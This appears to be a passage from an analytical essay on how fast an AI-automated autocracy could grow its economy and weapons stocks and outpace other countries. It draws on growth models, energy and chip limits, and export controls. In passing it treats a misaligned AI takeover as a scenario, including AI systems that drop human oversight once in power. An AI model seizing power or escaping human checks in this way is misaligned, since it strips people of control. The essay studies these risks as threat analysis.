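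The other reason is waste, which automation might not prevent. Soviet peasants slaughtered their animals rather than give them up. The number of horses fell by about half, and many of the new tractors merely replaced them. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials took people's pots and pans and melted them down in backyard furnaces, mostly into useless metal. *No, Autocracies Don't Make Economies Great*, an opinion piece in The UnPopulist, cites research by Unirule, a Chinese think tank that the Communist Party later had shut down. The research found that state firms that reported profits made losses once their subsidies were counted.

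Growth varies much more among autocracies than among democracies, which *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (2025) calls an autocratic gamble. The Loop's *Playing the long game* says that for every autocracy that does as well as China, at least one does as badly as Zimbabwe or Venezuela, and that autocracies tend to exaggerate their growth. *Asiaphoria Meet Regression to the Mean* reports that very rapid growth in developing countries tends to be brief and to fall back to the world average. In 1961 Paul Samuelson's textbook gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s, but the Soviet economy never came close.

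All these economies relied on human workers, so their slowdowns are weak evidence about an automated one, but their waste is more relevant. AI planners could probably work out what a steelworks needs better than Soviet officials did, and a state that mostly builds machines to build more machines has little need to know what consumers want. But an autocrat can still order a useless project, and AI systems trained for loyalty may be no more willing to object than frightened officials were. After a misaligned AI takeover, there would be no autocrat to please, so the state might waste much less.

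## What would speed the growth up or hold it back

Doubling times of about a year assume that the state keeps using today's technology and never runs short of anything. In practice it would keep improving its machines, which would speed growth up. But it could run short of copper, advanced chips or people for the few jobs that machines can't do, which would slow growth down.

### Learning curves

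Most products get cheaper as factories make more of them. A learning curve describes this as a fixed percentage fall in cost each time the total number ever made doubles. If machines cost half as much to build, the same industry can build twice as many a year, so its growth rate doubles.

Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many doublings of production it takes to halve costs. The whole economy needed about three. Computer chips needed only a fifth of a doubling, while parts of the chemical, energy and farming industries needed as many as ten. The only estimate for robots was one doubling, and it came from an investment firm that didn't publish its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

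The table shows what this would mean if the first doubling took a year and each later one were shorter by a constant percentage.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Time for 3 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 years | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 4.4 years |
| 5 | 2.6 years | 5.8 years |
| No learning | 3.0 years | 10.0 years |

Unless learning is very fast, it shortens the first three doublings by only a few months in total. It makes far more difference later, when outsiders may already have lost their chance to reverse the state.

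Cheaper robots alone would not produce this acceleration, because even free robots barely raise the growth rate in Binder's tables. Costs would also have to fall across heavy industry, where progress has been slower. Binder notes that the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the energy the chemistry requires, and that this ratio has barely changed in decades. Doubling the total amount of steel ever made would also take many years at today's output, while makers of humanoid robots can double their cumulative total in months.

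### Automated research

AI could also speed growth up by doing research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled two feedback loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Discoveries in one field help researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. Both work against the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find. In a simple simulation, growth rises to infinity within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors.

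Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give a condition for growth to accelerate once AI can do people's work:

λ/φ + β > 1

Here λ/φ measures how much technology improves with extra research, and β measures how much output rises with more machines and AI workers. λ/φ is about 0.32 in US data, so β has to exceed 0.68, which means that doubling all the machines and AI workers has to raise output by at least 60%. Economists usually assume that doubling every physical input would double output, so shortages of land or energy could reduce that gain a lot and β would still be high enough.

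Phil Trammell, in an interview with Epoch AI, objected that models of this type let research speed up without limit as researchers multiply. Engineers can improve an assembly line only so much in five minutes, no matter how many of them work on it. He added that people waste effort because nobody can hold a whole project in mind, and that larger AI systems might do better, so the models' estimates could be too high or too low. Davidson and Hadshar expect research that needs large physical experiments to speed up only after industry has begun to grow, which would delay some of the benefit past the first doublings.

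### Power plants that pay for themselves in days

The time an energy source takes to repay the energy used to build it limits how fast it can multiply. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it needs ten days to supply the energy for a second panel. An economy that ran on such panels could double in about a week at best, because new panels would start supplying energy for more panels before the ten days were up.

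An automated economy would grow much more slowly if it relied on today's solar plants. In the fourth essay of his series, Binder used the US tables to model an economy with robots, equipment running round the clock and no offices or canteens. With the present mix of fuels, its maximum growth rate is 1.15 a year, which means it doubles every seven months. If it ran entirely on electricity from today's solar plants, the rate would fall to 0.48 and each doubling would take more than seventeen months. A ruler who didn't care about the climate could make the economy grow more than twice as fast by burning fossil fuels.

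Binder then asked how good solar power could become after decades of engineering. Solar panels today typically last 25 years, but that durability is wasted in an economy that doubles every few weeks. A panel built to last one year could be a thin plastic film, like the sheeting farmers spread over fields. Robots would unroll it and staple it to the ground. Within about ten days, the whole system, including batteries made mostly from iron ore and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, would generate as much energy as it took to build. That would allow a growth rate of up to 35 a year if nothing else slowed it down.

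Building the smelters and factories that make the panels also takes energy, which lowers the maximum growth rate to 20 a year. Supply delays lower it further, to 16 a year, or one doubling every 16 days. Delays matter more when growth is fast, because energy tied up in an unfinished panel could have gone into something already producing. Over ten days, that energy would have grown to 2.6 times as much at a growth rate of 35 a year, but by only 2% at 0.8 a year.

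Most manufacturing steps take hours, and the slowest, refining copper and nickel, takes about a week. When doubling times are this short, shipping and waiting between steps can slow growth more than manufacturing does. Binder considered four designs, with and without batteries and long power lines. Even if materials spend up to twelve days on every link of the supply chain, the shortest possible doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

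These figures are upper limits on how fast energy production alone could grow. Factories don't yet make the light-absorbing layers on a large scale, and a catalyst in the batteries would have to last a year but has so far lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Other industries would also hold growth back. If energy were free but everything else stayed as it is today, Binder's maximum rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Robots and chips have even longer supply chains. Doubling in weeks is therefore possible late in the build-out, but outsiders who acted in the first few years would probably face an economy growing much more slowly.

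### Ore, oil and land

Fast growth would use up the best ores first, and copper is the main worry. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that a world economy five times its present size would need ore with only 0.25% copper, and about twice as much mining equipment per tonne of metal. Below roughly 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it takes at least a hundred times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and the world has plenty of aluminium ore. Overall, poorer ores would lower a growth rate of 0.79 by only about 0.02.

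Oil would run out sooner. Binder estimates that doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment would take 700 billion to a trillion barrels, out of about 1.5 trillion that remain. With current technology, there isn't enough oil to build a world economy five times as large. Gas would last longer, and coal would not run out at any plausible size of the economy, though burning that much coal would be a climate disaster.

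These limits apply to the world as a whole. A state that starts with 5% of the world economy and grows eightfold adds only about a third to the world total. That growth probably would not exhaust the world's copper or oil, but the state might have to buy both from countries that could refuse to sell.

Land is a more lasting limit, because no one can make more of it. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) shows that if land is essential, growth eventually settles at the rate of technological progress divided by land's share of income. If that share were 5% and technology improved by 1% a year, the economy would grow by 20% a year. Land could therefore keep growth from accelerating indefinitely but still leave it far above today's rates. This assumes that land's share stays constant. If nothing could substitute for land, its share would rise and growth would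 eventually stall, but Trammell and Korinek don't expect such a hard limit in the foreseeable future. The world uses less than a five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches it, though a small, crowded state might run out of room for solar panels much sooner than the world as a whole.

### Advanced chips

Every robot and AI worker needs computing power, and chip factories are among the hardest factories to build. In the LessWrong discussion of Binder's first essay, one commenter suggested that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck, since doubling their production every year might be difficult with current technology. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, even under pessimistic cost assumptions. If chip factories take longer to build, the state can build more of them at once.

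The commenter doubted that money could make up for long waits in such a complex industry, and thought chips might become the bottleneck by the fourth doubling, if not the first. Another participant said that the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints tiny circuits using machines that are very hard to make, but that manufacturers could expand production of older types more easily. Binder conceded that his model might not show a chip shortage because it includes the chip industry in a larger sector.

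Binder's answer is more convincing for an economy that has already built up its chip industry than for one starting from scratch, because early on no amount of spending can buy lithography machines that don't exist yet. But the commenter also thought that chips were unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion, so the dispute is mostly about when chips would slow growth and by how much.

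How fast the economy could grow depends on how much computing an AI worker needs. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the US workforce. They also calculated that the economy could grow by 30% a year if the computing for one worker cost $15,000 and people saved a fifth of output. If each worker needed ten times as much computing, growth that fast looked unlikely at 2023 prices. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years, enough to offset the extra computing.

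### Tasks that resist automation

Many economists expect AI to add far less to growth than any of these calculations suggest. Most of them doubt that machines will soon do all the work. There is less disagreement about whether growth would be explosive if machines did.

The most detailed case for slow growth is the model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which the scarcest tasks hold back the rest. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they calculate that if machines do a share *s* of the work infinitely well and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of

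(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. On that figure, infinitely productive AI in all office and other cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 18%.

This calculation assumes that everyone else stays in their old jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu instead assume that people and equipment move to whatever work remains, which changes the exponent to 1/(1 − σ). The table shows the results of both formulas with σ = 0.3.

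| Share of work automated | Output if nobody moves | Output if everyone can move |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times |

If nobody can change jobs, output stays below eight times its starting level even when 99% of the work is automated. If everyone can, output passes that level well before 90% of the work is automated. Both cases are unrealistic because some people could retrain and others couldn't, and no machine is infinitely productive. How quickly people can retrain may therefore matter as much as how many tasks machines can do.

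Jones and Tonetti's simulation of gradual automation now yields only 13% extra income by 2060, down from 19% in the January version, if machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor cites a fastest scenario of 13% growth by 2040 but expects at least 30%, mainly because automation could come sooner than Jones allows.

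Recent theoretical papers differ on whether the last tasks will be automated. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that growth can explode even when tasks depend heavily on each other, because data from automated work make machines better at that work and help to automate more of it, and data don't wear out. But the paper also finds that automation can advance quickly in a few sectors while people still do most of the work elsewhere. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that people stay necessary, even with unlimited computing, if a single essential physical task is impossible to automate, though nobody has shown that such a task exists.

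Checking the AI systems' work might be the last job left for people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human oversight would hold back growth even if it made up 1% of the work. An autocrat could speed up growth by skipping the checks, but would risk losing control of the systems. Systems that had already taken over would have no reason to keep human inspectors.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider a similar case, in which people don't trust AI with a quarter of all tasks and one task can't easily substitute for another. They think this could well keep growth below 30% a year. By their formula, output could still rise eightfold, the same three doublings that ended outsiders' chance to reverse the state in the earlier example. Outsiders would be safer only because the rise would probably take longer.

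### Slow adoption

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to take over little work in the next decade. According to MIT Sloan, he assumes that AI will be able to do only about 5% of tasks profitably within that time. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each, and estimates that total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) will rise by at most 0.66% over ten years. In June 2026, Acemoglu still expected a gain of around 0.55% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*).

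If he is right, no state will have an automated economy by the mid-2030s. But an estimate based on 5% of tasks can't show how fast an economy would grow once machines did every task.

In 2026 there were early signs that AI was affecting national statistics. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, at first found no effect in them, but later saw signs of a productivity gain in data revised upwards by March. Fortune (2026) reported that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson interpreted the 2025 figures similarly, though he wanted to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. Many firms still used AI little, while a small group had handed whole processes over to it.

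Slow adoption could also end abruptly. Trammell gives the example of someone who has to explain an idea by email and then discuss it on a call. If AI can write the email but can't join the call, the person may find it quicker to write the email themselves, because they will need to know exactly what it said. AI then saves no time until it can do both tasks, at which point it saves all the time they took. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly expect the largest gains to come from automating the last tasks, because each is one of the few remaining bottlenecks. Years of weak growth would therefore be poor evidence that a state was far from full automation.

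### Regulation

Governments could require human supervision, restrict the data that AI companies train on or limit the largest training runs. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules could delay explosive growth but are unlikely to prevent it. They cite England, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines to keep its industrial technology at home. People smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers anyway from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI rules to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but not stopped it.

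The ruler of an AI-run state could waive any rules that slowed its growth, so regulation would mainly slow the countries that might intervene. Rules adopted before anyone had an automated economy could still help outsiders by delaying the start of growth everywhere.

### If machines did all the work

The economist Benjamin Jones, reviewing a 2021 report by Davidson, doubted that even full automation would cause explosive growth. He pointed out that growth in the leading economies had risen by about three percentage points since before industrialisation, never by anything like thirty. At 30% a year, people would be about 1,000 times richer after 25 years. He also argued that more machines often don't give people more of what they want. In 2018 one farmer with a single combine harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours, but corn is now so cheap that such feats hardly affect GDP. Self-driving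 cars would replace drivers, but doubling the number of cars wouldn't get anyone across town faster.

This argument works well for living standards but less well for a state that wants steel and missiles. Trammell and Korinek note that machines that can build more machines may multiply quickly even while consumer services still depend on people. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may go on doing for decades include running a kindergarten and rewiring a renovated building. A shortage of kindergarten teachers wouldn't slow steel production, but a shortage of electricians might.

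Benjamin Jones also expected workers and owners of old equipment to block changes that would ruin them. Davidson replied that if a single region let automation go ahead, either others would follow or that region would dominate the world economy. An autocrat who no longer needed the workers would be well placed to run such a region.

Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that widespread automation, followed by explosive growth, will happen this century. They define explosive growth as 30% a year for the whole world, which is much harder to reach than rapid growth in one country. In his exchange with Davidson, Benjamin Jones allowed that 30% annual growth was more plausible if it lasted only a limited time, such as a decade. At that rate, an economy grows eightfold in eight years.

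## How a head start becomes a larger share of world output

An economy that grows eightfold in eight years threatens its neighbours much more if their economies have not grown than if they have grown eightfold too. How long other countries have to reverse an AI-run state therefore depends on how large its economy is compared with theirs, and on how soon they automate as well.

### If nobody else automates

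Suppose a state produces a share *s* of world output and grows at a continuous rate *g*<sub>A</sub>, while everyone else grows at *g*<sub>B</sub>. After *t* years the state's output has multiplied by e to the power *g*<sub>A</sub>*t*, and everyone else's by e to the power *g*<sub>B</sub>*t*. The state matches the rest of the world combined after

T = ln((1 − s)/s) / (g<sub>A</sub> − g<sub>B</sub>)

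years. The table uses a growth rate of 0.03 for the rest of the world. For the state it uses either 0.70, which means doubling about once a year, or half that. The three starting shares are roughly those of the United States, the European Union and Canada in Forethought's figures.

| Starting share of world output | Time to match everyone else at 0.70 | Time at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 years | 3.4 years |
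| 15% | 2.6 years | 5.4 years |
| 2% | 5.8 years | 12.2 years |

These times leave out the slow start of the build-out, which would add several years.

A state that starts at half the size needs only about one extra doubling to reach the same share of world output. The US economy is more than twelve times the size of Canada's, yet a state of Canada's size would need only about four years longer than one the size of the US. Halving the growth rate, by contrast, more than doubles every figure in the table.

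The formula also treats all other countries as a single opponent. If the US were the only country willing to act, a state with 2% of world output would match US output after 3.8 years, two years before it matched the rest of the world combined. GDP shares are a rough guide, since a country that makes a lot of machinery starts with more useful industry than its GDP suggests.

### If rivals follow

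Other countries would probably automate too during those six years. Binder points out that if the US gave up automation and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base, and that even if both agreed not to automate, every other country would still be free to do so.

Suppose rivals start automating *L* years after the leader and don't grow until then, and everyone's automated output doubles every *D* years. During the head start, the leader's output grows by a factor of 2<sup>L/D</sup> relative to theirs, and the ratio stays fixed after that. The next table shows the leader's resulting share of world output if *D* is one year.

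| Starting share | Six-month head start | One year | Two years | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32% | 40% | 57% | 84% |
| 15% | 20% | 26% | 41% | 74% |
| 2% | 3% | 4% | 8% | 25% |

If output doubled every six months, a one-year head start would have the effect shown here for two years.

A small state gains little from a short head start. Davidson considered an extreme case in which a single AI company acquires $1 trillion of factories and equipment and has nine months before others catch up with its AI. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of such capital, so the company would have to double its stock every month to overtake it. Davidson at first thought growth that fast was unlikely. He later found it more plausible, because the company's AI might by then have improved itself far beyond human level.

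### If growth keeps speeding up

When growth accelerates, the ratio of a larger economy's output to a smaller one's rises instead of staying fixed. In Davidson's hyperbolic equation, Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), the growth rate is *k* times current output. An economy twice as large therefore has twice the growth rate, and a smaller rival falls further behind even if it automates on the same day.

The curve reaches infinity after 1/(*k*Y₀) years. If the leader is *R* years from that point, a follower *L* years behind on the same curve is *R* + *L* years from it, and the leader's economy is (*R* + *L*)/*R* times the size of the follower's. With a one-year lag, the leader's economy is an eighth larger when it has eight years left, twice as large with one year left, and eleven times as large with five weeks left. The ratio rises even though the lag is constant, because an economy on this curve grows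 by a larger factor each year.

In Davidson's example, a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3% a year. If both economies speed up until they double every two years, and the lead is still 14 years, the larger economy is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times the size of the smaller one.

Once the leader reached the limits of technology, others could catch up, unless it had used its lead to claim resources that nobody else could then get. Davidson's example is energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth. Waiting for an AI-run state's growth to level off would therefore be very risky for outsiders who wanted to reverse it.

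### Davidson's case for outgrowing the world

Davidson's 2025 essay argues that if growth is hyperbolic, meaning that larger economies grow faster, the country with the largest economy should eventually produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. He then considers four objections.

Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy, so their growth depends on the size of their trading bloc. The US produces about a quarter of world output, and the other countries would outgrow it if they traded only with each other. A country or bloc can therefore outgrow everyone else only if it already produces more than half of world output. A country below that threshold would struggle to bargain its way past it, because the others could refuse to trade with it and its share would shrink towards zero.

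The US and its allies together already produce slightly more than half of world output. A single country might also produce more than half if it automated first. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, and Davidson calculates that an eightfold gain relative to everyone else would take the US to about 70% and China to two-thirds. A state whose output doubled every year would need a three-year head start to make that gain.

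The 50% condition applies only if larger economies grow faster. When growth is steady, a state with 2% of world output can still overtake everyone else, provided the others don't automate, as the first table shows.

The second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. If the US stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, already knows. Davidson imagines that a sudden break cuts every country's output to a third of its earlier level. A country that had more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half. If its output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually and avoid the drop.

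This reply works for a giant economy but less well for a small one. A state with 2% of world output would lose access to 98% of the world's production, while everyone else would lose access to 2%. Its output would probably fall much further than theirs.

Davidson finds the third objection fairly convincing. Other countries can copy technology that the leader has to discover. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, included a graph of how performance improved with more computing. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier for others to reproduce. Foreign buyers can also take robots apart, or train their own AI on the answers of a model they pay to use.

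The leader would also have strong commercial reasons to help its rivals. Most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside any one country, so a US company with excellent AI could earn a lot by showing German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. If several AI companies competed for such deals, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

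The last objection is that breaking away sets a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal owners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, so members of a bloc might prefer not to break away at all. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that the government of a single country could prevent part of its economy from splitting off. An autocrat who controls the whole automated economy would have even less to fear from a split.

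Davidson concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, deliberate effort to keep its technology from spreading. He doubts that the US would make this effort as long as its companies compete with one another. A small group that had seized power in a coup might make it, because obedient AI systems would let the group run the government and economy as a unit and forbid profitable sales that would spread the technology.

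### How quickly technology has spread

Japan, South Korea and China all grew faster than the US for decades, partly because they could adopt technology that already existed. By 2022, output per person was about $52,000 in the US, $47,000 in Japan and South Korea, and $19,000 in China. Catching up took decades even though these countries had good access to foreign machines and know-how for much of that time. Copying at that speed would make almost no difference to a contest in which output doubles every year.

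Poorer countries have often waited longer for new technologies. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, cites a study by Comin and Mestieri of 25 technologies in 139 countries. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, and personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years after. New technologies have been reaching poor countries sooner, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how much they use them has widened. The essay also reports that Britain's output per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today.

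The essay models a poor country that automates in the same way as the leading economies, but later. Machines replace workers once they are cheaper than labour, so the lag depends on how fast machine costs fall and how much less cost-effective machines are, relative to labour, in the poor country. If machine costs halve every three years and machines are ten times less cost-effective there, the lag is about ten years. With a ten-year lag, average income in developing countries after 25 years is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag.

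The essay assumes that fully automated economies grow by 18% a year. If output doubled every year instead, even a six-year lag would leave a follower with 1/64 of the output it would otherwise have had. But the countries most able to confront an AI-run state are richer than Mali, with high wages and reliable electricity, so they would probably automate much sooner.

How fast other countries could copy the leader's technology would also depend on their own AI. Human engineers might need a year or two to take apart a new robot, work out how to make it and set up a factory. By then the leader could have replaced it with a better one. Engineers with AI nearly as good as the leader's might copy the robot faster than the leader had designed it, since they would start with a working example.

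*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* argues that technology leaked unusually easily during the Industrial Revolution because spies had decades to steal from an entire economy. By contrast, a company could keep its AI advances to itself, and rivals might have only months or a few years to steal them.

### How far behind the copies of today's AI are

Open-weight AI models are a useful measure of how fast AI spreads, because anyone with enough chips can download and run them. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the gap at 93 days on 3 December. The leading open model was Chinese, and the best American one was 177 days behind.

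Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly, a skill closer to those a robot needs. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Public tests may understate the gap because developers of open models can train for them. Raschka adds that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

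The estimates also disagree about the trend. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported in October that, according to Bloomberg Intelligence, the best Chinese models scored only 3% below their US rivals, compared with 15% earlier in the year. But a small difference in scores can take months to close. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months because Chinese labs were losing access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models.

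If a lag of three to ten months in AI became an equally long lag in automating industry, and output doubled every year, the leader's output would grow by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.8 relative to other countries, which is too little for a small state to outgrow the rest of the world.

The industrial lag could be much longer, however, because a country with a good model still needs chips to run it on. According to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, the US had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing and China had 14%. If both countries had the same model, the US could run about five times as many AI workers as China. The lag of a few months also depends on several labs working on similar ideas and some of them publishing their results, and an AI-run state would be unlikely to publish anything.

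### Export controls as a brake on copying

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, and since 2025 it has repeatedly changed the scope of the controls. In January 2025 it expanded them with the AI Diffusion Rule. Hogan Lovells (2025) explained that the rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide and covered the weights of closed models, the numbers that make up a trained AI. The US never enforced it. BIS, the bureau that runs US export controls, announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and formally did so in November 2026. In January 2026 another rule made it possible to license chip sales to China. According to the Federal Register, it allowed shipments of each product up to half the volume sold for use in the US.

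In November 2026 the US tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been avoiding the need to import chips by renting them in data centres abroad. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence if a foreign data centre will give companies from China, Russia and about 20 other countries access to more computing than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The rule also covers most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US considers diversion likely.

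Some chips have got past the controls. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* describes allegations that intermediaries smuggled $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. But the controls still seem to hurt Chinese developers. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips, and Chinese-made replacements are much weaker. Nvidia rates its Rubin chip at 50 quadrillion calculations a second for running AI models, while the figure for Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT is 2 quadrillion.

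Models are harder to control than chips, at least for a country that sells access to them. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The labs used the answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation.

That June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, and noted that it covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone until the government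 lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days later, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China was far enough and getting no clear answer. Most of the proposed policies implied that a larger lead was always better. An AI-run autocracy would probably also want as large a lead as possible, and it could cut off foreign users without worrying about lost customers or lawsuits.

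### What a closed state could keep to itself

Britain banned mechanics from emigrating and machines from being exported, but the bans failed, which suggests that a state may struggle to keep its technology secret. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, found from official records that the policy became increasingly contradictory and unenforceable, despite officials' ingenuity. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* gives the example of William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter who slipped out of Britain and took the new methods abroad.

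But the people who held most of Britain's industrial secrets could emigrate. In an automated economy, most of the equivalent knowledge would be in AI systems, and few humans would understand enough of it to be worth recruiting. A state that exported no robots and sold no access to its AI would also block the two easiest ways to copy its technology. Outsiders could still try to hack it or take apart captured drones, though its AI might be better at defence than theirs at attack.

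Spying has helped countries catch up before, but not by much. East Germany ran a large network of informants in West German industry. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, estimate that without the information these informants supplied between 1970 and 1989, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality pieces of information, and industries already close to the West German level gained the most. Even so, West German productivity was 3.6 times East Germany's, according to ITIF (2020). The Soviet Union often did worse. According to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017), its stolen technology frequently led to dead ends because backward industries had trouble using it.

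In that case a closed autocracy was stealing from an open society. Countries trying to copy an AI-run state would have to steal from a closed society, which is harder. The AI-run state could keep reading their research and downloading their open models.

Secrecy can't stop others from inventing the same things, though. If several countries are only months behind in AI when the state closes its borders, they may automate soon afterwards without copying anything. Closing the borders would help the state most if it were already years ahead, or if others lacked the chips to follow.

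### What isolation would cost

A state that hoarded its technology would lose the income from selling it, which could have paid for foreign machines and materials. It would also have to make every essential part itself. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* points out that a project that hoards its innovations might fall behind one that sells them.

Suppose a state starts with 15% of world output. If it trades freely, suppose its output doubles every year and its rivals begin growing at the same pace two years later. Its share rises to 41% after two years and stays there. If it isolates itself, suppose its rivals begin four years later, but its own output doubles only every eighteen months. Its share then takes three years to reach 41% and peaks at 53% after four. After that, the rivals grow faster than it does because they still trade with each other, and its share falls to 41%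 by year six and 15% by year twelve.

In this example, isolation gives the state an advantage only between years three and six. That might be enough for a ruler who planned to use the advantage immediately. The later decline would not happen if the state rebuilt the industries it had cut itself off from. If isolation didn't slow the state's growth, a four-year head start would give it 74% of world output, and it would keep that share.

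A ruler could also avoid much of the cost of closing the borders by closing them later. In the first years the state would need foreign machine tools, chips and precision gears, and could pay for them by selling older AI models and simpler robots. It could stop trading once its own factories made replacements for these imports.

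## How factories become military strength

Even a state that no longer needed imports could lose a war to countries that already had large armies. To resist them, it would have to switch part of its industry to making weapons, stockpile them and get them to the fighting. Binder notes that war planners funded Leontief's input-output tables to find out how fast industry could make that switch.

### Stocks, flows and losses

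A state's yearly arms output is its total output multiplied by the share it gives to arms. A larger share slows growth, because resources spent on arms can't go into building factories. Suppose an economy doubles every year when it reinvests its whole surplus. Each doubling takes fifteen months if it gives a fifth of that surplus to arms, and two years if it gives half. A ruler who followed the turnpike theorem and built factories first would therefore be weakly armed early on, when outsiders had the best chance of winning.

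Countries go to war with the weapons they already have. From one year to the next, that stock changes according to

S<sub>next</sub> = (1 − w)S + A − L

where *S* is the stock, *w* the share that wears out or goes out of date each year, *A* the year's arms output and *L* the losses in war. In an invented example, outsiders own 100 units of weapons and *w* is 10%, so they have to make 10 units a year to stay at 100. The AI-run state starts with 10 units and makes 2 in the first year, after which its arms output doubles annually. The last column assumes that the outsiders mobilise in year 4 and make 30 units that year, 70 the next and 100 a year from then on.

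| Year | State's arms output | State's arsenal | Outsiders' arsenal, no mobilisation | Outsiders' arsenal, mobilised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 21 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 16 | 34 | 100 | 120 |
| 5 | 32 | 63 | 100 | 178 |
| 6 | 64 | 121 | 100 | 260 |
| 7 | 128 | 237 | 100 | 334 |
| 8 | 256 | 469 | 100 | 401 |

The state makes more weapons than the unmobilised outsiders from year 4, but its arsenal doesn't overtake theirs until year 6. Mobilising gains the outsiders two years. They raise their output tenfold, but then it stays flat while the state's keeps doubling.

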